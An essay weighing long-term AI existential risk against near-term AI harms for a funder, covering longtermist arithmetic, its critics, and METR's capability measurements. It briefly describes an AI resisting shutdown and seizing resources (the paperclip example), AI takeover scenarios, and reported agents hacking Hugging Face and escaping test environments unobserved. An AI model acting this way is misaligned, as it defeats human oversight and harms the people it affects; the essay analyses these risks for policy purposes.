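Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if we want the greatest total welfare, we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill defend a broader claim, strong longtermism, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The future will probably contain far more people than are alive now.
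2. The welfare of those people matters as much as ours.
3. Some of our actions can change the far future in lasting ways that we can foresee.
4. Per dollar, the best of these actions do much more expected good than the best near-term spending.
5. When so much is at stake, we ought to do what is best.

The first premise concerns the average future population across many possible futures, so a small chance of an enormous population can account for most of it. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ people, because humans might spread through the galaxy or create conscious digital minds. They also test the argument with a much lower estimate of 100 trillion, the total if ten billion people lived on Earth each century for a million years.

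The second premise rules out discounting welfare merely because it comes later. With a discount of only 1 per cent a year, the welfare of someone a thousand years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as ours. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument fails with even a modest discount of this kind, but say that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Governments discount future benefits in cost-benefit analysis partly for a different reason, which is that money invested today can buy more later.

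The argument for the third premise relies on states of the world that last once they begin. Extinction is the obvious case. Another is rule by an AI system that has taken control, or by a dictator who uses advanced AI to put down every rebellion and then hands power to a machine that shares his goals. Some philosophers hold that the absence of future people is bad for nobody, because those people never exist. This objection applies to extinction but not to the takeover and dictatorship cases, in which a large population may well exist and what we do now affects how well those people live.

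If there will be 100 trillion future people, the one-in-100,000 cut in risk makes each $100 spent on AI safety as valuable as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to this result, and they aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term work. When they wrote, only one major foundation made the safety of advanced AI a key focus.

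Some philosophers accept the argument only up to the fifth premise. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects what he calls the Stakes Principle, the idea that high enough stakes override our other duties and our freedom to favour our own projects. Other moral views limit how far benefits to different people add up. On such a view, curing headaches might never outweigh a death, however many were cured. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views directly than to accommodate them.

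Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but raise a political objection. They think a government that let the loss of future generations outweigh everything else could cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and that voters would remove it from office. They argue that a government that funded only measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass.

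They would leave longtermists to persuade citizens to pay a little more for measures that mainly benefit the future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, such projects would receive $1.65 billion annually.

### Big bang, low bar

A simpler argument, from ordinary safety practice, is that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar should be for taking it seriously. Price and Connelly had urged this principle on the editors of *Nature*, and Price (2024) returns to it in *Big bang, low bar*. He means the title to be a slogan for the principle, as memorable as "correlation is not causation".

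Price's main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, had warned his managers months earlier that rubber seals in the boosters could fail. When the forecast for the launch was below freezing, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers.

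NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed its engineers and reported that they thought the true figure was about one in 100. Price suggests that for a technology that might kill everyone, even commercial aviation's standard of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights would be a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

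Price concludes that the two sides of the AI debate carry different burdens of proof. Courts require strong evidence to convict because a wrongful conviction is so bad. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one could kill them. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be worse than either error, so Price thinks people who want to set it aside must meet an exceptionally high standard. He adds that their expertise alone isn't enough, since they must also consider how likely they are to be wrong.

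Price acknowledges some differences between the two cases. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, and NASA had procedures, however badly they worked, for hearing the warning. Experts on AI disagree about a kind of system that nobody had built when Price wrote. A difference that matters more for a funder is that the Thiokol engineers had an easy and reliable remedy, waiting for warmer weather. The closest equivalent for AI is to delay a dangerous system, whereas a research grant might not make the system safer.

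A risk can therefore be worth taking seriously without being the first to fund work on. For example, an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide might wipe out humanity, so NASA had good reason to survey the sky for them, at a cost of $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill cite a remaining chance of one in 150 million that one will hit the Earth in the next century. Even counting 100 trillion future people, they estimate that spending another $100 on finding the last of these asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than spending it on bed nets.

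The evidence needed to act on a warning also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An emergency room can examine healthy people because an unnecessary test does little harm. An unnecessary research grant also does little harm, but a long halt to AI development could delay medical treatments that people need, so a warning strong enough to justify the grant might not justify the halt. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk and doesn't ask for long-term risk to come first.

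### Pascal's mugging

If terrible outcomes deserve attention even when improbable, anyone might be able to demand money by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But if he decides by multiplying each reward by its probability, the stranger only has to keep increasing the reward until Pascal hands over the wallet.

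Price answers that we should listen to warnings from people with relevant expertise, and that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answers the objection that the danger is fanciful. It doesn't fully answer the objection about the grant, because the chance of disaster can be substantial even if the chance that this grant prevents it is minute. If $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 800,000, a $1 million grant cuts it by about one in 800 million, which looks like the stranger's offer again.

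The resemblance is misleading, however. One taxpayer's share of a flood barrier is also very unlikely to save the city, but the barrier as a whole may well work. The stranger's offer is equally hopeless no matter how many people pay him. A funder worried about the mugging should therefore ask whether all AI safety research together, if adequately funded, would have a realistic chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it would, the small size of her own contribution is no reason to withhold it.

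The longtermist argument is more vulnerable to the problem of very small probabilities than an argument that counts only people now alive. With at most eight billion lives at stake, the case for reducing a risk fails once the reduction is small enough, but with 10²⁴ future people, almost any reduction is enough to support it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to their argument. They introduced the lower estimate of 100 trillion future people partly so that the argument wouldn't rest entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures.

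### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Another objection is that we have no idea how our actions will affect people thousands of years from now. A woman who drives to the shops may delay a stranger by a few seconds, and as a result he later has a different child, with different descendants. One of them might start a war or prevent one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such accidental effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out when we compare two choices. A grant for AI safety is different because it is meant to have a particular effect. They think it is too pessimistic to say that such a grant is as likely to do harm as good.

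Greaves and MacAskill give more attention to the possibility that we are missing the considerations that matter most. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without imagining the benefits of modern science. They answer that a rational person can only use the information available, and can allow for possibilities nobody has thought of in the calculation. This defends the medieval donor's reasoning but not the results of the donation, and a foundation cares about the results of its grants.

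Research that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up the development that safety researchers fear. That possibility weakens the argument based on people alive today as well as the one based on future generations. The foundation can partly avoid this risk by choosing projects that add little to what models can do, such as research on how developers would notice a loss of control.

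Cluelessness about long-run effects also applies to the hiring audit, so it is no reason to choose the audit instead. An audit changes who gets which job, where people live and whom they meet, and nobody can predict the consequences over a thousand years. A funder who ignores unknown long-run effects must ignore them for both applications. The audit still has the advantage that its intended effect would come soon enough to check.

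### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Critics of longtermism usually attack its moral assumptions. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts those assumptions for the sake of argument and challenges the calculations.

Thorstad first challenges a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ people in all. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this cut is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to bring the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.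 We can't do much about the risk in the distant future, so Thorstad thinks we should count only our effect on the risk in centuries near our own.

The second mistake is to forget the other dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad develops the point with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each. The expected value of the future is then

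**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and halving the risk in this century only raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2 per cent, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century, because humanity would still face the same risk in every later century.

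In this model, a high risk of extinction doesn't make prevention more valuable, and if the same money always removes the same number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Yet people who want more money for preventing extinction tend to stress how high the risk is.

Thorstad applies both corrections to a well-known estimate that biosecurity spending could save a year of life for between $18 and $50. He assumes that the total risk is 20 per cent a century and that the spending reduces biological risk in this century only. The cost then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

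Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Ord and others believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which technology has become dangerous before we have learned to manage it, and that the risk will fall sharply if we survive. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Halving this century's risk would then gain an expected 100 centuries of human life, compared with half a century if the risk stayed constant. A funder who gave this account only a 1 per cent chance of being right would still value the halving at about one and a half centuries, three times its value under constant risk.

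The reply is a good one, but longtermists now need a reason to expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time. Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak. Settling other planets might help, and so might advanced AI that remained under human control. But each generation would have to keep its own risk low mainly for the benefit of later ones, and people today are not very good at that.

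Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists calculate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than how many are likely to be born. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and many others. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. Longtermists may answer that groups with large families will come to dominate, or that digital minds could multiply much faster than people. Thorstad doubts that children will keep their parents' preference for large families for centuries. He grants that digital populations might grow enormously, but points out that anyone who values numbers this highly may then have to put the safety of digital minds before the safety of humans.

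The table below shows the effect of these objections. It keeps Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts existential risk by one in 100,000, and changes only the number of lives that depend on avoiding extinction.

| Assumption about who counts | Lives at stake | Lives saved on average by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Future births if birth rates stay low | 30 billion | 300,000 |
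| Ten billion lives a century, with a 20 per cent risk in each | 50 billion | 500,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate | 100 trillion | 1 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ |

Malaria nets would save about 250,000 lives for the same money, so Thorstad's corrections reduce AI safety's overwhelming advantage to the point where the two options are close. Nets would save more lives in each of the first three rows if the assumed one-in-100,000 reduction in risk is ten times too optimistic, and AI safety would save more in all three if it is ten times too pessimistic. None of his objections reduces the figure in the first row, because the eight billion people alive today would die in a catastrophe whatever happened to later generations.

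## The case for work that serves both

The foundation can fund only one of its two applications, whichever arithmetic it accepts. Several researchers think the choice is less stark than it looks, and a funder can accept any one of their reasons while rejecting the others. Some argue that present harms and future catastrophes share causes and remedies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many small harms could add up to a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control, but still want society to spend far more on defending itself against disaster.

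### Shared causes and remedies

In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the split between the two communities a "false binary". They find that both sides blame competition between companies and weak accountability, want stronger regulation, and often support the same proposals. Both also seem to worry about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse.

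Path dependence is probably the best reason to accept Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning against treating near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Suppose a government passes a law this year that lets inspectors examine the training data and test results of hiring software. If it later needs to inspect a model that might escape control, it will already have trained staff, a legal power that courts have tested, and companies that are used to handing over records. Without that law, companies may spend the same years designing products and signing contracts on the assumption that nobody will inspect their systems.

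*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar point about fairness, accountability and transparency. It classes them as problems of ethics rather than safety for now, but argues that they could eventually affect human survival if AI gains much more influence over the world. The report also warns that a technique that makes self-driving cars safer might fail on more capable systems, and that its early success would give people false confidence. An inspector trained on hiring software might likewise approve a dangerous model because it passed the only tests she knew.

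Shared causes also don't give the two sides the same priorities. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement over how likely AI is to become uncontrollable underlies many of the other disputes, including how to divide resources. They add that the sides differ in values, since one tends to focus on benefiting the greatest number of people and the other puts the disadvantaged first. They want to stop the argument from becoming as polarised as those over climate change and Covid-19, which is a good aim but doesn't settle how a foundation should split its budget.

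Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, argue that people often treat two disputes as one. The first is about how likely a particular risk is and how much damage it would do, and the second is about the political effects of discussing it. The suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to fend off regulation belongs to the second.

Sætra and Danaher suggest that both communities assess risks using the methods of corporate risk management, such as a risk matrix, which plots the likelihood of each event against its impact. In their illustration, discrimination by AI systems is extremely likely but has a lower impact than extinction, while "runaway AI" is unlikely but has a very high impact. A chemical company similarly prepares both for spills at its plants and for its whole business becoming unviable. A company can treat a risk, tolerate it,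 transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it, so a sceptic could agree to put extinction on the matrix and then argue for tolerating it.

This would make the argument more orderly, but it wouldn't settle much. Sætra and Danaher say their placements are hypothetical, and the dispute is about where to place runaway AI. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, for example, would not call it unlikely. Even if everyone agreed on the placements, a chart couldn't show whether a likely harm of moderate size should be funded before an unlikely one of enormous size.

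Some critics would also refuse to fill in the risk matrix. Emily Bender has said that people who warn about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Sætra and Danaher doubt that the matrix would change such critics' minds. They see a slim chance of a political truce limited to a few measures that both sides want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. The safety community has a practical reason to seek a truce. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and suggests that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants.

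### How small harms could add up to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further than connecting the two sets of problems, arguing in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that enough near-term harms could themselves destroy humanity's prospects. She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden, large-scale event that either kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover. In accumulative risk, by contrast, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

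| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | The system can reach almost every part of society | Disruptions pass through particular sectors and reinforce each other |
| Course | Rapid, with nothing to hold it back | Slow weakening, then collapse after a trigger |
| Oversight needed | Central control of advanced AI, like that over nuclear weapons | Many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find |

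The standard example of decisive risk is a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. It might prevent people from switching it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips, and seize every resource it could use. Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which the harms build on each other:

1. AI-generated propaganda and fake evidence have made it hard for people to agree on what is true, and mass surveillance has damaged their trust in government.
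2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable.
3. Criminals have broken into household devices such as refrigerators and linked them into networks that can attack power grids.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once.
5. Financial markets collapse, and riots follow.
6. People divided by years of disinformation resist attempts to restore order, while errors in AI systems spread to healthcare and communications.
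7. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Society could survive any one of the first three developments. They matter because they remove the means of recovering from the blackout. With stable markets and trusted officials, the blackout might mean a terrible month rather than the end of a civilisation.

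Some of this is less far-fetched than it was when Kasirzadeh wrote. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. That is still far less severe than disabling the electricity supply of three continents, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely her scenario is.

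The last step has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a global shock would be irreversible, because most economies and governments came through it.

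Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and that researchers should simulate it and monitor society for early warnings of a critical threshold. She leaves open where any such threshold lies, and until that is known, a funder has no good way to tell a harm that brings collapse closer from one that society will absorb.

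Kasirzadeh's argument favours work on harms that weaken something much else depends on, such as the power supply, the financial system or public trust. She doesn't claim that every social harm carries an existential risk, which would let anyone justify any near-term project as a way to reduce that risk. A project to protect a national grid from AI-assisted attack clearly fits her argument. The case for the hiring audit is much weaker, since unfair rejections might add to public anger, but one audit would hardly change a country's ability to survive a blackout.

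### Resilience without superintelligence

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was one of Lazar's co-authors on the 2023 essay that questioned the urgency of extinction risk. He and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies and public services adopt methods far more slowly than researchers invent them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they predict that people and organisations will stay in control of systems much more advanced than today's.

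They offer this as the middle of the range of possible outcomes rather than a certainty. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad that people are studying them. But he and Kapoor oppose drastic policy that assumes superintelligent AI will be hard to control. They think such policy would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. To deal with catastrophe, they favor resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks.

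In autumn 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI safety and effective altruism communities on one major point, that the world spends far too little on defence against catastrophe. Their main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At that rate, the whole world would pay $8 billion to $16 billion a year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main cause is that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

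They think cybersecurity is even less prepared. Specialists have become fairly good at limiting the cost of everyday attacks but rarely model an attack that would disable a large part of the internet at once. Insurers don't make up for this, since Lloyd's, the London insurance market, declines to cover the most severe attacks by states.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI amplifies dangers like these but doesn't create a new kind of danger that alignment could remove. A company can train its own model to refuse questions about making pathogens, but that doesn't stop someone from getting the answers elsewhere. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring help control an outbreak whether the pathogen came from an AI-assisted terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat.

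This position is appealing because a funder can act on it without first deciding what she believes about superintelligence. Shulman and Thornley, who take existential risk from AI seriously, arrived at a similar list through different reasoning. Their package also included vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and AI safety received only a small share of the money. People who disagree completely about whether AI could take over can therefore agree on much of the spending.

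But resilience protects best against dangers that stay roughly the same while society prepares. It protects less well if AI systems learn to find new weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them, or if progress takes a few years rather than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. In that case, a funder would also want research on controlling the systems themselves. Their case therefore supports doing more work on resilience, which is useful under every forecast, more strongly than it supports doing less of everything else.

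More money for biosecurity and cybersecurity mostly brings sceptics of superintelligence closer to the safety community. It leaves out much of what the AI ethics community cares about, including discrimination by AI today. A stock of vaccines doesn't help a woman whom Grok has undressed in a photograph or a man whose application a computer has rejected because of his disability. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about slower damage. They point out that people who get answers from chatbots click through to news sites far less often, which speeds the decline of journalism, and they connect this with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

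### How far the communities work together

If the two communities have so much in common, one might expect their members to study similar subjects and write papers together. Two literature reviews give rather different impressions of whether they do, largely because they measure different things.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety researchers study. They searched two large databases for AI publications with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. By the time they finished the search on 1 November 2023, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references, starting from eleven influential works. They screened all the papers, kept 383, and sorted these by the type of risk each addressed.

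The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted input. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included work on whether an advanced system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of AI safety extends ordinary engineering, and that the field should welcome people who don't accept predictions of existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by philosophical argument, and rejects defining the field in a way that sharply separates catastrophic harms from others.

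The search terms partly explain the result. "Robust" is a common word in papers on handling bad data, many written by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community. The search also left out most preprints and the online forums where people who worry about loss of control publish much of their work, and it ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The review is good evidence that safety research is broader than its public image, but it doesn't show that people who fear a catastrophe often work with people who study discrimination.

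Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove papers that didn't belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were "mixed", meaning they contained terms from both lists. Another 44.6 per cent used only safety terms, and 45.9 per cent used only ethics terms.

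They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same camp. This is strong separation, because the figure would be about 50 per cent if the camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random.

However, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were mixed, meaning that their work used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own camp. These two figures give exactly 83.1 per cent overall if everyone in the count belongs to one of the two camps, with no separate mixed group. The calculation therefore appears either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one camp. If it leaves them out, it omits the people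 who connect the communities, and the camps are less separate than the headline figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors account for 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two sides. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most academic networks have a few very well-connected members, and this one would depend on them even if the camps didn't exist.

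A more telling measure is how many pairs of researchers are linked through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, against 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. So the two groups are somewhat further apart than chance would explain. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

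Roytburg and Miller want the communities to collaborate more. They suggest, for example, a shared test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. They also suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for the causes of discrimination. These ideas are sensible, but their study measures how rarely the communities work together, not whether they would achieve more if they did. Two groups with different skills may sometimes do better work separately.

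### When the best project serves only one aim

These arguments don't settle where additional money should go, because a project can help with both near-term harms and long-term risk and still do less for each than the best project devoted to that problem alone.

Suppose a third team asks the foundation to pay for a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would serve both aims. Companies would have to tell a public body when their systems caused or nearly caused serious harm, and the body would look for patterns and publish warnings, much as aviation authorities do. Reports about Grok could have alerted other companies to the abuse of image tools, and reports about OpenAI's agents could help other laboratories secure their test environments.

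Two other projects are more specialised. A legal fund for people whom hiring software has unfairly rejected would win compensation for some of them and encourage employers to be more careful, but would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Equipment for checking that another country's data centres have stopped training a dangerous model might make an international slowdown possible, but would not help a rejected applicant.

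An invented example shows when the shared project is the best choice. Suppose $1 million does 100 units of good against near-term harms if spent on the legal fund, 100 units against long-term risk if spent on the verification equipment, and 60 units against each if spent on incident reporting. The legal fund and the equipment each help with only one aim. A funder who gives the two aims equal weight values incident reporting at 60 and each specialised project at 50, so she should choose incident reporting. If she gives near-term harms 70 per cent of the weight, she should choose the legal fund, which is then worth 70 to her, while incident reporting is still worth 60. Incident reporting is the best choice only if each aim gets between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. If it did only 40 units of good against each, it would never be the best choice.

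Funders with strong views on either side should therefore usually prefer a specialised project when they act alone, but they may do better by acting together. For example, one funder might care only about near-term harms and another only about long-term risk, with $1 million each to spend. This example assumes that a second million for incident reporting achieves as much as the first.

| What the two funders pay for | Good against near-term harms | Good against long-term risk |
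|---|---|---|
| Each pays for her own specialised project | 100 | 100 |
| Both pay for incident reporting | 120 | 120 |
| The near-term funder pays for the legal fund, the other for incident reporting | 160 | 60 |

A funder focused on near-term harms and one focused on long-term risk both gain if they pool their money for incident reporting, even if neither cares about the other's aim. But each would gain even more if the other paid for incident reporting while she spent her own money on her preferred work, so they need an agreement that both can trust. Distrust between the two communities makes such agreements harder to reach, so a funder has a practical reason to want better relations between them even if her priorities never change.

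The result also depends on how the shared project turns out. If the law requires companies to report only injuries to people, the incident system will record a harmful chatbot conversation but miss an agent that escapes its test environment and is caught before it does damage. If the law covers only the largest AI developers, the system will record the escape but miss biased hiring software sold by a small company. Before funding a project presented as serving both aims, the foundation should estimate how much the project would achieve for each and compare that with the best specialised alternative.

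## Whether language model progress makes catastrophe likelier or nearer

A funder who gave long-term risk 30 per cent of the weight in 2021 might give it 60 per cent today, because of what language models have learned to do since. Her reasoning would probably run like this:

1. Language models have improved faster than informed people expected.
2. This progress brings dangerous capabilities nearer.
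3. The nearer those capabilities are, the likelier a catastrophe becomes, or the less time there is to prepare for one.
4. Money spent now can still help.

She concludes that money should move towards long-term risk. The evidence for her four premises is uneven, and a funder could accept the first two without moving any money.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a job. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent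 can run by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This average hides a lot of variation. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

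*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The trend since 2024 is faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months, and at four months the horizon grows eightfold a year.

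In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Long horizons are hard to measure because a single result can change the estimate greatly when there are few long tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *k* is 1 and METR has only ten tasks of eight hours each. A model that completes seven of them would have an estimated horizon of about 19 hours, and a model that completes eight would have one of 32 hours, so one lucky result could add about 13 hours to the estimate.

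Even the reliable values are easy to misread. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be. Its two-hour tasks correspond to what a new hire could do in two hours, not what an employee who knows the project could do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check, but two or three times shorter on a random sample of tasks inside AI companies. A 16-hour horizon would then mean about eight working weeks on the first kind of task and five to eight hours on the second.

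Experiments with working programmers have given much less dramatic results. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true gain may be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

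### Whose expectations progress has beaten

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on specific tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the field had given it 8.6 per cent.

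The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked panellists to predict the longest task that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Mythos reached 3.1 hours on METR's chart before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

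People who expected very fast progress have been wrong too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI could write code without human help by 2027. By January 2026 the group had moved that date to the early 2030s, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group brought its forecasts forward again.

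So the first premise is true of many forecasters but not all, and it justifies moving money only for funders who relied on the slower forecasts. A foundation that set its budget in 2023 expecting models to improve this fast has learned nothing new from their progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Better test scores aren't dangerous in themselves. The AI company employees who called in July for help with a slowdown were worried about AI research being automated, because each model could then help build a better one. On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of such automation so far, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees.

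METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In the spring, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress was speeding up, partly because an unusually large increase in computing power might explain Mythos. METR's finding makes that explanation less likely.

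METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The table applies that share to several of METR's estimates, with the old pace set to 1.

| Estimate | Pace of improvement | Pace from AI's help alone |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| The same index with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 1.1 |

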